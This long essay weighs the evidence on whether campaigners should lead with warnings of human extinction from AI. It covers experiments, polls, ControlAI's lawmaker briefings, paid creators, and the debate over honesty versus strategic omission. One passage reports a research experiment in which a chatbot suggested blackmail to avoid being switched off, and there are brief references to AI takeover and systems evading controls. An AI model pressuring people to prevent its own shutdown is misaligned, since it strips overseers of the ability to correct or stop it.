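Critics of extinction warnings often say the warnings divert attention from bias, misinformation and other harms AI already causes. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this with proper control groups and on a much larger scale than any of the studies above. They recruited 10,800 people for three experiments between February and June 2024, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States.

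Each group saw five news headlines with short opening texts about existential threats from AI, its immediate harms or its benefits, except for one group that saw none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in content but not tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much impact they would have.

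The headlines about existential threats raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause such threats by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They didn't consistently lower concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, people rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference just missed statistical significance after correcting for the number of hypotheses. The third and largest experiment found a difference of 0.11 points in the opposite direction, well within what could occur by chance.

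In every group, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, but they rated the impact of both about equally. That is odd if they were taking extinction literally, though a scale that stops at ten leaves little room to rate extinction above a serious harm.

This is good evidence against the idea that hearing about extinction makes individuals care less about present harms. It doesn't settle whether institutions, which have limited money and time, would pay less attention to them. A ministry that hires five people to study the loss of control over AI may be unable to hire five more to study discrimination, even if its staff care about both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, makes this distinction and treats the effects on funding and regulators' attention as an open question.

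The first experiment also invited people to support and sign a petition for responsible AI development. The petition would be one of the few measures of action in this literature, but the published article focuses on the ratings.

### Concern without priority

Polls find a good deal of concern about AI, but much less sense that it is urgent compared with other problems.

| Outcome | Result | Who and when |
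|---|---|---|
| Belief | 22% thought extinction from AI within 50 years at least moderately likely | US adults, 2023 |
| Worry | 72% worried little or not at all about AI | US adults, 2023 |
| Worry | About 60% were concerned about losing control of AI | Various polls up to 2025 |
| Support | 70% agreed that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority | 1,001 US voters, July 2023 |
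| Support | 87% wanted developers to prove that systems are safe before release | UK, published 2025 |
| Priority | AI ranked below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment | Five countries, June 2025 |

The two results on worry can both be true, because people can tell a pollster they are concerned about something they hardly ever think about. Many more people also support precautions than believe extinction is likely. Someone who thinks extinction unlikely can still want somebody to prevent it, and the British question about proving safety didn't depend on extinction.

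The 2023 figures on belief and worry come from Rethink Priorities, as Wilson reports them. YouGov ran the British poll for ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns to ban superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human). The last row comes from the Seismic Foundation's survey of about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. In that survey, 60% were concerned about AI's effect on relationships and 57% about its effect on jobs, while 31% were confident that AI would benefit humanity.

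All of these polls predate the summer of 2026. Public opinion had already turned against the industry that spring, when voters in an NBC News poll reported by Transformer viewed AI less favourably, on balance, than ICE, the American immigration enforcement agency. But Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) points out that Americans had turned against AI over jobs, electricity bills and data centres long before they heard much about extinction. A fall in AI's popularity is therefore poor evidence that the warnings are working.

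Axios also describes a change in how outsiders understand the numbers. Researchers may think of a 10% chance of catastrophe as one uncertain estimate among many, but a passenger who heard that figure from an aircraft maker's head of safety would refuse to board. If most people react to warnings about AI the same way, a speaker doesn't need to convince them that extinction is probable.

### Briefing politicians about extinction

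The most detailed account of a campaign that leads with extinction comes from ControlAI. Its staff write to politicians, ask for a meeting, and tell them directly that AI could cause human extinction. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* describes García Martínez's meetings with more than 70 British parliamentarians between late 2024 and May 2025. A little over a third sat in the House of Commons, about as many in the Lords, and the rest in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

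ControlAI asked politicians to sign a statement publicly acknowledging the concern that AI poses a risk of extinction and calling for regulation of the most advanced systems. People had told the group at the outset that no politician would sign a statement so strongly worded, but one in three of those its representative met did.

García Martínez starts by showing politicians the Center for AI Safety's statement, letting them read the list of signatories, and explaining who Hinton and Bengio are. She found that opening with her own claim about the risk invites the reply "How so?" and leaves an unknown adviser to prove the whole case. After that, she explains how the systems work, with as little jargon as possible: developers "grow" AI from data rather than writing its behaviour line by line, so even they understand little of what goes on inside. She also compares AI with bridges, medicines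 and aircraft, whose makers have to demonstrate safety before the public may use them.

The objections she heard differed from those of the academics in Gates's interviews. Between 80% and 85% of the politicians were only slightly familiar with AI, mostly from using chatbots for simple tasks. One staff member told her that ChatGPT was good only for chicken recipes. A parliamentarian assumed that a company's board would stop anything really dangerous. Others suspected that technology executives talk about extinction to attract investors. She replies that Hinton left Google to speak freely and that some employees have given up valuable shares.

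ControlAI has since grown quickly. According to ControlAI (2026), about half of the British lawmakers it briefs now back its campaign. By March 2026, with fewer than 15 staff, it had briefed 279 lawmakers in several countries and more than 90 US congressional offices. More than 110 British lawmakers supported the campaign, and the House of Lords had held two debates on the subject. ControlAI later reported briefing over 300 lawmakers.

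These results refute the prediction that politicians would never sign such a statement. They can't show that leading with extinction works better than another message, because ControlAI didn't brief a similar group of politicians about a different topic, such as fraud or jobs. The politicians who agreed to a 45-minute meeting were probably more interested than those who ignored the emails. The rise from a third to a half may reflect better briefings, more alarming news, or politicians feeling more comfortable signing once colleagues had. ControlAI also counts its own successes and uses them to raise money.

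It is unclear how much the supporters have committed to. ControlAI says they recognise superintelligence as a threat to national security, which someone could believe without expecting human extinction. Signing is also much less politically risky for a politician than voting against her own party.

ControlAI's message to the public is blunter and less exact than its briefings. Its home page, *Superintelligent AI*, has the headline "Top experts say AI poses an extinction risk on par with nuclear war". The statement those experts signed called for making the risk from AI a priority alongside nuclear war, but didn't say the two risks were equally large.

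### What politicians did in September 2026

On 8 September 2026 the MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to ban superintelligence in Britain and commit the country to seeking an international ban. More than 70 MPs and peers then asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it, but the government replied that a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Seventy is a lot of support for an idea that hardly any politician had discussed two years earlier, but it is a small minority of the Commons and Lords, which together have well over a thousand members.

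Jacob Coxon's resignation that same week drew more response from the US Congress in a few days than any campaign had. Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* describes proposals from dozens of members of both parties. Representative Ro Khanna called for a new federal agency and for "kill switches" to shut down dangerous systems. Senator Bernie Sanders invited colleagues to a private briefing, and he and other progressives pushed for a ban on superintelligence. Senator Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the committee responsible for much technology policy, said on television that "this is scary stuff". *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) treats the American and British bills as parts of one movement.

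This counts against the view that warnings of extinction can't affect politics. But Coxon was an insider who had given up his job, he posted only weeks after the public had learned about the Hugging Face break-in, and colleagues still at Anthropic confirmed what he said. An adviser quoted in the Hindustan Times article thought it was the first time most politicians had heard from a researcher at all. A campaign group that repeated Coxon's words without his history couldn't expect the same reaction.

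Alarm also did not lead directly to measures against extinction. The bipartisan bill that seemed most likely to pass dealt with nuclear and biological threats that AI might enable, and would require developers to test their models with government experts. Those tests could also help with loss of control, depending on what they cover. Hindustan Times reported little sign that a deadlocked Congress would pass any federal law on AI models. President Trump said he had no concerns about AI causing human extinction and worried about losing to China, according to The Indian Express' *US lawmakers seek new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn of extinction*.

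ControlAI wanted more than testing, and its founder, Andrea Miotti, had already shared a draft ban with congressional offices of both parties. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Miotti rejected the AI companies' own proposal to slow down, arguing that a slower route to superintelligence leads to the same outcome. Someone who shares his fear but thinks extra time would let researchers solve alignment could still prefer the slowdown.

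### Paying online creators to spread the warning

ControlAI and similar groups also pay people with large audiences to talk about AI. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reports that all the videos on ControlAI's own YouTube channel drew just over 8,000 views in 2025 and early 2026, while a single paid collaboration drew 1.6 million. ControlAI also sponsored an episode of the popular science programme SciShow, which drew 1.8 million. The Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the 2023 open letter, has funded 30 such projects and plans to spend $100,000 a month. The Frame Fellowship, an eight-week programme for experienced creators, requires 60% of their output during the programme to deal with AI's effects on society.

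Video views don't show whether viewers changed their minds. The best evidence that the audience acts is the number of messages people have sent to politicians through ControlAI's website. In March 2026 ControlAI counted more than 160,000 messages from over 30,000 people in the United States and Britain, or about five each. It has since reported over 195,000 messages to American officials alone. Writing to a politician takes more effort than answering a poll, though a ready-made form makes it fairly easy. ControlAI's figures don't show how many of these people had seen a sponsored video, or how many agreed with the campaign before they found the form.

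Not all of the creators believe the warning. Hank Green, who hosts SciShow, wrote that he leans towards thinking it "silly to think AI would kill us", though he takes the other side seriously and has interviewed people with a range of views. His doubts may make him more credible to sceptical viewers, but viewers could also assume from the sponsored episode that he shares the sponsor's fears.

Creators also have a strong incentive to exaggerate. Drew Spartz, who runs a channel about AI safety, made a video about an experiment in which Anthropic's chatbot suggested blackmail to avoid being switched off. The video did badly until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail deep in the research paper. It then drew 10 million views. The new title may have been defensible, but a creator who learns from its success will look for the most frightening detail in the next paper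 too.

Jeffrey Ladish, who runs Palisade Research, told the same gathering of creators that he introduces himself to strangers in bars and taxis as an AI researcher and tells them that everyone might die. He said they usually want to hear more. This is only an anecdote, but if people strongly tended to avoid the subject of death, we would expect the opposite reaction.

### What happens if the warnings look wrong

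After the open letter and the one-sentence statement of 2023, some people in the field worried that the campaign had succeeded too early. If AI capable of causing extinction was still more than ten years away, then by 2028 the public would have seen many useful products and some of the ordinary harms that critics had predicted, but no catastrophe. Politicians who had staked their reputations on the warning would look foolish, and nobody might be willing to listen when the real danger arrived.

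As a remedy, they proposed admitting uncertainty about the date, explaining why some decisions can't wait, and avoiding needless quarrels with people who work on present harms, who might appear to have been right. Others replied that AI would keep doing startling things even if progress were slow, so few people would conclude that the alarm had been unfounded. A further reply was that people who benefit from AI every day could come to see it as harmless.

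So far the optimists have been closer to the truth. Attention faded after 2023, but the warnings from that year had not become an embarrassment by autumn 2026, when far more politicians were repeating them. The embarrassment may only have been delayed, because Coxon's warning referred to the end of the decade.

The higher the probability of extinction a speaker gives, the more her credibility would suffer if a decade passed without catastrophe. Suppose a listener is undecided between a forecaster who puts the risk of extinction over ten years at 10% and another who puts it at 1%. If humanity survives, the listener should favour the calmer forecaster only slightly, by 0.99 to 0.90, or about 52% to 48%. If the first forecaster had said 90%, the odds would be 0.99 to 0.10, and the listener should be about 91% confident in the calmer one. Few people do this calculation, and many will remember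 "could kill us all by 2030" as "will kill us all by 2030". They have less reason to feel deceived if the speaker often repeats both her estimate and the much larger chance that humanity survives past that date.

### The case for campaigning on jobs and power

Many people who fear extinction think the movement should campaign on things that already make the public angry. Transformer illustrates the movement's limited appeal with a March 2026 march past AI companies' offices in San Francisco, a city with a long tradition of protest. The marchers, who called for the companies to stop racing one another, numbered between a few dozen and a couple of hundred and were mostly white men. Alex McCoy of Humans First argued that talk of extinction doesn't bring hundreds of people onto the streets, but that concerns about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres might. He thinks these problems all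 arise because a few unaccountable investors and executives hold too much power.

Trippenbach and colleagues describe how such a campaign could reduce existential risk. Public anger about chatbots and teenage suicide might lead politicians to require safety tests before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers. Regulators could then use the same powers against more extreme dangers. Trippenbach and colleagues compare this with the environmental movement, which joined separate worries about air, wildlife and energy into one lasting political cause.

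They also acknowledge that it could go wrong. A government might respond to the anger with age limits for chatbots and consider the matter closed. Anton Leicht has a similar fear, that a broad movement would drop existential risk. The two causes already conflict over data centres. A local ban on new ones would please residents worried about their electricity bills, but ControlAI says it doesn't support such bans because they do nothing about the extinction risk from superintelligence.

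Which side is right depends largely on the law. Compulsory testing by independent experts could catch both a chatbot that encourages self-harm and a system that evades its controls, if the law is broad enough to cover both. A tax on companies that replace workers with AI would do little about extinction. A campaign that starts from jobs therefore needs someone who cares about the wider danger, and has already said so, to take part when politicians draft the bill.

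Coalitions of this kind exist. The Future of Life Institute's head of communications told The Philadelphia Inquirer that AI was the only issue on which Steve Bannon, Ralph Nader, Glenn Beck and Bernie Sanders were fighting for the same thing. The four, along with labour unions and a conservative think tank, had endorsed a declaration calling for keeping humans in charge and holding AI companies accountable. The wording is so broad that people can sign for very different reasons, as they could with the 2023 statement.

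Extinction warnings have also given the industry a label for its opponents. Political funds backed by Meta, OpenAI and allies of President Trump call the AI safety community "doomers" and accuse it of obstructing American progress and promoting rules that favour Anthropic. Merve Hickok, who leads a nonprofit that works on fairness and accountability in AI, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that money on both sides has polarised the field, so policymakers either embrace AI safety or push back against it while civil rights get too little attention. The experiments by Hoes and Gilardi couldn't test her complaint because it is about institutions.

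### Rhetoric after the attack on Sam Altman's home

Early on 10 April 2026, somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. Transformer reports that officers found a manifesto with the names and home addresses of other AI executives. It also reports that the man had written online about existential risk and had posted 34 messages over a couple of years on the public chat server of PauseAI, an activist group. A blog in his name had discussed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. PauseAI condemned the attack and all violence.

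Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, was among the industry figures who quickly blamed the "doomers" and their incendiary language, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Transformer suggested instead that the field had issued its warnings before building a movement that could turn fear into political work.

Neither explanation has much evidence. If the allegations are true, we would know what the man had read and written, but not whether he would have turned to violence without those ideas. Millions of people have heard the same warnings and attacked nobody. It would be equally wrong to say that ideas played no part. Somebody who is certain that a handful of executives are about to kill everyone can persuade himself that burning down a house is the lesser evil, and speakers who express such certainty ought to take this possibility seriously.

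Switching to another message would not necessarily be safer, because a campaign about unaccountable billionaires could inflame somebody as easily as one about superintelligence. Much of the social media approval for the attack came from people outside the field, and Transformer compares it with the adulation of Luigi Mangione after the killing of the health insurance executive Brian Thompson in 2024. That hostility was towards rich and powerful executives, and people could share it without believing that AI might cause extinction. Within two days of the attack, police also arrested two people over shots fired at Altman's house, then released them while they investigated. The two were reportedly unconnected with the first man.

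Transformer also points out that climate activists have talked about existential stakes for decades without a matching rise in attacks on oil executives. The comparison is mildly reassuring, but few climate activists claim that everyone could die within ten years.

The actions a speaker urges probably matter more than whether she mentions extinction. The Center for AI Safety hired John Sherman to lead its public engagement and parted with him a little over two weeks later, after clips emerged of him telling podcast listeners that people ought to respond to the AI race by burning down the companies' laboratories. Sherman said he regretted the words and had meant that people would reasonably want to shut the industry down. Speakers can warn that AI might kill everyone without using such language. A listener who believes the warning and sees no lawful way to act on it is in the most dangerous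 position, so a speaker who frightens people should also tell them whom they can write to, what they can vote for, and why violence would make a political solution harder to reach.

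## Honesty, trust and the cost of leaving out the main reason

People who argue for openness about existential risk often make two claims at once, that speakers owe their audience their real reason and that openness works better. Different evidence bears on each. If openness won fewer votes and recruits, the second claim would be false, but a professor might still owe a student the truth about why he invited her. Evidence that openness wins votes also wouldn't by itself show that a campaigner who talked about fraud instead of existential risk had wronged anyone.

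In the discussion of *A Dissent on Honesty*, a commenter suggested that perhaps we should be more willing to lie than the average person, or less, and that we could only find out which by observation. Someone replied that a community trying to build an accurate picture of the world together should lean towards truth from the start, because lying makes that harder. AI safety is such a community, since its members rely on each other's estimates of a danger that nobody can measure directly.

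### Soares's case for courage

A few months before he and Yudkowsky published their book, Nate Soares urged people to say what they believe about the danger "loudly and often", even if they work in policy. His argument in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025) is mainly practical. By courage he means speaking plainly, not harshly. A speaker can be polite, tell a senator that he needn't agree, and work with him on other things, as long as she has said what she thinks the main problem is.

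Soares argues that listeners take social cues from how a speaker treats the belief that AI could kill everyone. If she seems embarrassed by it, they will treat it as embarrassing too, and they are more likely to take it seriously if she presents it as an obvious and serious threat. He thinks she has good grounds for confidence because Nobel laureates, heads of AI companies and some of the most cited researchers share the concern.

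He then argues that talking about a lesser concern does harm. It takes up time in the meeting, and it can sound evasive, because a person who expected everyone to die would be unlikely to ask for annual reports. It may also alienate a listener who shares the larger fear but dislikes the smaller proposal. The speaker will also find it harder to say a year later that extinction was the problem all along.

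Soares suspects that many people expect to feel uncomfortable saying something far from what everyone around them seems to believe, and mistake that discomfort for a sign that listeners would react badly. Some do speak up, but so apologetically that they get a poor response and then blame the subject.

His favourite example is a dinner with an elected official in late 2024. He had encouraged the other guests to speak their minds, but the boldest thing anyone said was that future AIs might help Iranians make nuclear material. The official replied that he had much bigger worries. He feared that self-improving AI systems could wipe out humanity, and thought this could start in as little as three years.

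Soares also describes how people responded to advance copies of the book. He and Yudkowsky approached roughly seven national security professionals. Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. People they could reach through a distant acquaintance, such as the economist Ben Bernanke, mostly endorsed it too. But few of the celebrities they emailed without an introduction replied, and most people who work in AI declined to comment. Some members of Congress praised the book privately, but none would do so in public.

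Soares is less sure what to make of SB 1047, a Californian bill that would, roughly, have required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had advised its drafters to be much more explicit about extinction. The legislature passed a weakened version, which the governor vetoed. A friend of his who had helped to write the bill concluded that it had been slightly too controversial. Soares noticed that national politicians such as Ted Cruz and J.D. Vance talked about AI regulation as a burden on an ordinary young industry. To him, this suggested that nobody had told them about the danger. He admits that the episode fits both views.

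### What commenters disputed

Readers' most basic objection was to the evidence. One commenter, who had been too cautious in the past and welcomed the post, still found the argument only moderately convincing because it relied so heavily on the endorsements. Soares and Yudkowsky had good reason to collect the strongest endorsements they could. The commenter wanted proper research into which kinds of message achieve which aims with which audiences.

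Even a representative set of endorsements would not show whether the book appealed to officials more than one about bioterrorism would have, because nobody tested such a book on similar officials. The official at the dinner was already worried about extinction, so his answer shows that the other guests had misjudged him, but not how an unconvinced official would have reacted.

Several people disagreed about SB 1047, and one asked which of the bill's opponents would have supported a stronger version, since the AI companies and investors who lobbied against it surely wouldn't have. Soares replied that he had wanted a differently designed bill, focused directly on the risk of extinction. He recalled thinking at the time that such a bill would be less likely to pass but would do more good for the public debate, though he acknowledged that hindsight might have affected his memory. The claim that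 such a bill would help the debate is weaker than the claim that candour wins votes, and much harder to test.

The same critic thought politicians had become more receptive almost entirely because AI had improved. Soares answered that congressional staff had received him well since the summer of 2023, and that blunt advocates were responsible for much of the progress since then. Someone who wrote a report mostly in 2023 remembered fierce private resistance to printing the words "extinction" and even "AGI", and thought the trade-off between honesty and effectiveness had disappeared by 2025. Soares's friend similarly argued that even if courage worked in 2025, it might have failed two years earlier. The evidence from September 2026 has the same limitation, because politicians were then reacting to alarming news as well as to plain speech.

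Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety research group Redwood Research, agreed that speakers shouldn't seem ashamed but objected to presenting a belief as obvious when the audience doesn't find it obvious. Listeners may wonder whether the speaker thinks they are stupid, and may not feel free to ask why she believes it. When people ask him about AI, he tries to show which of his claims he thinks are easy to accept (AI will matter enormously) and which are harder (it might try to take power). Soares replied that he didn't want anyone to feign certainty. He wanted people who argue among themselves over whether the risk is 25% or 90% to remember that they agree the situation is reckless, and to begin by saying so.

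One of those on the 25% side objected that, at 25%, there are many ways a movement to stop AI could make things much worse, so he couldn't honestly announce that AI development should simply stop. He compared this to Iranian leftists who said the Shah's regime should end, and were right in a sense, but got a revolution they hadn't wanted. Another commenter pointed out that people with such doubts often tell outsiders only that a halt is naive, and leave out that they would love to see one if it could be done well. The first commenter agreed that he had sometimes made this mistake and said he was trying to correct it.

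Soares also claimed that hardly anyone who has studied the issues thinks the danger is "really small". Commenters named a well-known sceptic who had reportedly put it at around 1%, and one commenter had met other educated people who put it no higher. Soares replied that he had allowed for exceptions, but survey evidence suggests there are many. In AI Impacts' December 2024 round, at least a quarter of the researchers who replied gave 1% or less. Soares could answer that publishing AI papers is different from studying the arguments about extinction, and Gates found in 2022 that most researchers hadn't heard of alignment. But the people who study those arguments closely are often those who were already worried, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

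He made that claim while criticising people who believe the danger is large but tell audiences to care "even if" it is tiny. The tactic may also fail, because many listeners have learned to ignore appeals to small chances of enormous disasters. Nanda's pitch requires only a 1% chance of extinction, but he avoids the problem by also giving his own, much higher estimate.

### Is it smarter to avoid the subject?

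The website for Soares and Yudkowsky's book answers this question directly. Soares, in *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, gives four reasons to think that it isn't:

- It is dishonest, and people are good at noticing. Arguments that a speaker privately thinks secondary tend to sound slightly wrong, for the same reasons that she thinks them secondary.
- It is probably unnecessary, since frank conversations in Washington have gone better than attempts to talk about deepfakes instead.
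- It misses the point. A good law on deepfakes or bioterrorism would look quite different from one that stopped companies from building superintelligence.
- There may be no time to lead people gradually from familiar problems to the unfamiliar one.

The first argument is partly moral and partly practical, and the practical part is the least secure. Soares gives no evidence that politicians can tell a sincere worry about bioterrorism from a tactical one. People also don't always punish dishonesty when they notice it. Chicago Booth describes research by Huppert and Levine on when and why people see dishonesty as valuable in a leader.

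The third reason matters more. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a campaigner meets 100 politicians, and that 40 will support her if she talks about bioterrorism but only 30 if she talks about extinction. Suppose also that half of those who later discover her main reason withdraw their support. If she talks about bioterrorism, she will end up with fewer than 30 supporters only if more than half of the 40 find out. But if the law they support does only half as much about the danger she fears most as a law won by talking about extinction, the 40 help her only as much as 20 would, and she would have done better to talk about extinction even if nobody ever found out.

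Soares accepts that the problems overlap and that job losses and bioterrorism are serious in their own right. He also says that he and Yudkowsky claim no expertise in politics. He doesn't mention another reason for candour, that listeners may reject a speaker's main claim and still take her proposals seriously. In an endorsement on the page, for example, Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's AI centre, says he is sceptical that AI is on course to cause human extinction but still thinks the book's proposals for global safeguards deserve serious consideration.

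### Is it lying to hide a belief?

Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, who ran an AI company called Conjecture, made a much harsher accusation in *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (2023). They had talked to many people who privately wished that progress towards AGI would stop but publicly supported responsible scaling policies, under which AI companies promise to add safeguards as their models become more capable. These people said they were being realistic, and they avoided stating anything false. Leahy and Alfour answered that hiding a belief is lying if it predictably leads others to believe something untrue.

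They also described how staying quiet harms other people. When Leahy and Alfour called for a halt, politicians and others told them that they were in a minority and most of the AI safety community disagreed. Each person who kept quiet made this seem truer, and so made it riskier for the next person to speak. A view can look extreme for years if hundreds of people privately hold it but each waits for the others to speak. The open letters and the one-sentence statement on extinction helped by letting many people speak at once.

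Leahy and Alfour, unlike Soares, argued that people should be honest even if, as far as they can tell, honesty makes catastrophe more likely. Their reasons were partly practical. They thought that political manoeuvring has more unintended effects than people expect, and that juniors copy their leaders. They also admitted that honest people would suffer for their honesty in the short term.

Some of the people Leahy and Alfour accused may never have held the belief they were said to be hiding. Paul Christiano, whom they singled out for his silence, replied that he didn't think he had ever hidden his views, and that he often said the risk would be lower if everyone could agree to build AI later and more slowly. Another commenter said that many of the accused expected good regulation, without a general pause, to bring the risk below 10%. People who believe that can support regulation without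 hiding their views. A third commenter objected that accusing people of bad faith without strong evidence makes it almost impossible to discuss anything with them.

In a reply to Leahy and Alfour on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter said that "mislead" was a fairer word than "lie". He also pointed out that someone who wants a $20 minimum wage can campaign for $15 because it might pass. This isn't dishonest unless she conceals that she would prefer $20. The comparison is a good one, but everyone knows that the $15 campaigner wants higher wages. If a campaigner conceals her fear of extinction and talks only about bioterrorism, a politician may not know what her main worry is.

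Alfour answered his critics in *On Lies and Liars*. He counts as a lie anything that predictably makes people more wrong about the world or about what the speaker thinks, including omissions and technically true statements. He accepts that some lies are justified, such as lying to a murderer who asks where your friend is, and that people can lie by accident. With a definition this broad, we can no longer tell whom to blame from the fact that someone lied. But the disagreement is largely about vocabulary. Huppert and Levine define dishonesty as "communicating in a way that fosters false beliefs in others". They include dodging questions, but don't call all dishonesty lying.

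In the discussion of *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, Eli Tyre more usefully distinguished leaving out one's main worry from lying about it. He had talked to a number of people in or near policy jobs while evaluating grants. Many, he thought, feared an AI takeover more than AI-designed biological weapons, but campaigned on the weapons because that was easier to defend. He didn't call this lying, because they also feared the weapons and nobody in politics volunteers every belief. But they would be lying if someone asked them directly about a takeover and they made the risk sound smaller than they thought it was.

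The rule can be hard to apply. At a Senate hearing, Gary Peters asked Jason Matheny, who runs the research institute RAND, what risk AGI posed and how likely it was to matter soon. Matheny said that he didn't know and that it was a really difficult question, then recommended standards, audits and controls on computing power. One commenter thought this couldn't accurately reflect Matheny's views. Another thought the senator was mainly asking about timing, and that almost anyone could sincerely say they didn't know the answer to that. Matheny's answer was candid if he really didn't know, but nobody in the discussion could show what he privately believed.

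The overall result still troubled Tyre. He thought officials who might act in time were taking advice from people who believed AI could transform the world within a few years but didn't say so for fear of losing credibility. Established advocates also worried that blunt newcomers would make the work harder for everyone, which pressured the newcomers to conform. He admitted that these advocates knew politics far better than he did, and he had heard second-hand of someone in Washington who lost standing for saying they feared an AI takeover.

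People who campaign for frankness can mislead too. In October 2023 ControlAI sent a truck around Parliament Square in London showing a video of Christiano giving a 10–20% chance of an AI takeover. The back of the truck carried a slogan attacking responsible scaling. The quotation seems to have been accurate, but a commenter thought passers-by might assume that Christiano agreed with the campaign, although he supported responsible scaling policies. Another commenter, who worked for Christiano, complained that the campaign had at first been anonymous. Its website later named Andrea Miotti as director and said he also worked at Conjecture.

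### Two accounts from organisers

In the discussion of Soares's post, one writer describes recruiting people on grounds other than extinction risk. They had struggled with the question for about a year at PauseAI. At first they thought that anyone who joined, for whatever reason, would eventually come to fear extinction, as people who become vegan for the environment often come to care about animals. Recruiting this way also seemed easier, because more people would listen.

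Campaigning on copyright turned out to be harder than expected. The organisers of Artists Against Generative AI, a Facebook group with about 80,000 members, agreed to share PauseAI's material, but nobody responded. Media campaigns about copyright also got little attention. The writer never worked out why, but concluded that even a success would have built momentum in the wrong direction. They now think extinction should be at the centre of everything PauseAI does. When PauseAI protested that Google DeepMind had broken safety commitments made at a summit in Seoul, it used signs, speeches and a comic sketch to explain that the broken promises mattered because of the risk of extinction.

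This is useful evidence against the idea that people from other causes are easy to recruit. It doesn't show that a message about extinction would have worked better, because PauseAI didn't send the same artists one. The artists may have doubted that a group worried about superintelligence would do much for illustrators. The survey by Trippenbach and colleagues, in which jobs did better than extinction, suggests that extinction isn't the better recruiting message.

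The other account comes from student groups in effective altruism. An organiser complained that some people she knew thought existential risk from AI was a very big problem but too strange to mention to newcomers. They introduced global health and animal welfare first, and when they got to AI, they talked about misuse to build trust before admitting what they feared most. She would not have objected if this order had reflected their beliefs, but in a couple of cases they chose it to warm people up.

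She also worried that organisers who became frank about extinction would keep playing "persuasion games" about other things, for instance by overstating their confidence that a particular course or job would help. Being vague about the remedy leaves out something just as important as the danger.

Another organiser defended the gradual approach. She said that she might have time for only two sentences at a club fair, that most people need to hear a strange idea several times before they take it seriously, and that every politician or health official thinks about how to phrase things. She argued that "We aren't taking the risks of AI seriously enough" is as honest as "there's a decent chance AI could kill us all", and that people receive it very differently. The first organiser replied that she wanted to tell clever students what she believed and why, even where her reasons sounded stupid,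 and hear where they disagreed, rather than repeat arguments in new forms until everyone had accepted them.

Rewording an argument until people accept it can hide a mistake, as can choosing course readings for their appeal. A student who knows from the start what the organiser believes can look for weak steps in the argument, which is a practical benefit of openness even if the group loses some members.

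### The case for starting elsewhere

Telling a listener about interpretability before extinction doesn't deceive her, just as starting a medical course with cells doesn't deceive students about death. Hobbhahn's experience suggests that hearing the mechanism first may even help her. But she should hear about extinction before she has to make any important decision.

Many people also have several sincere reasons for working on AI safety. A researcher may enjoy the mathematics, want hospitals to have reliable software, and fear a catastrophe, and which of these motivates her most may vary from day to day. If she talks to doctors about hospitals, she has chosen the reason that is relevant to them. It would often be inaccurate to insist that only her most alarming reason is the real one.

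Organisations have a further difficulty because their staff have different reasons for doing the work. If five of ten people at a nonprofit fear extinction, three worry mainly about dictatorship and two just like the research, a poster that gives extinction as the group's reason misrepresents half of them. A broad phrase such as "severe risks from AI" may be the most accurate description they can all endorse. They could still add one sentence saying that their reasons differ and that several of them fear human extinction, which would tell a newcomer much more.

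Overconfidence also misleads people. If Alfour is right that the test is whether listeners end up more wrong, a speaker who believes the risk is 20% but sounds certain fails it, as does one who never mentions the risk. A speaker may gain by sounding moderate in Washington, or by sounding terrified among activists or on YouTube. To avoid both mistakes, one of Soares's commenters reasonably suggested that speakers work out which claim they can make with confidence and state it without embarrassment, even if it's only that the threat is real and society should do more about it.

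These points justify a great deal of selective emphasis, but they don't justify giving a false answer or choosing a reason so that the listener won't guess the main one.

### A professor and a doctoral student

Suppose a professor invites a student to spend four years on an interpretability project, studying how AI models work internally. The professor thinks there is a one-in-five chance of an existential catastrophe from AI, and he took up the subject for that reason. He also likes the science and believes hospitals will need models whose decisions they can explain. He could describe the project with any of the five degrees of openness.

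| Degree | What he tells her | What she probably believes afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Opening with extinction | "I think there's a one-in-five chance that AI ends in disaster for all of us. I want to spot a dangerous plan before a model acts on it." | His main reason |
| Naming it among other reasons | "It's lovely science, hospitals need it, and I'm afraid we'll lose control of these systems." | His reasons, perhaps in the wrong proportions |
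| Mentioning it only when asked | "We want to find out how a model represents a plan." | What the project is, but not why he does it |
| Giving other reasons in place of his own | "I do this because hospitals need models they can explain." | That he is mainly interested in medicine |
| Denying it | "No, I've never taken the extinction talk seriously." | The opposite of the truth |

The last two are deception, even though hospitals do need such models. He could honestly say the same thing about hospitals to a student who asked what the research was useful for.

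The middle row is the difficult one. Leaving out his fear is harmless if the conversation is short, he would answer questions frankly, and he would run the project the same way whatever he feared. It becomes deceptive if she says, "So this is about medical software?" and he lets her think so. He hasn't said anything false, but he now knows that she has misunderstood and is relying on it.

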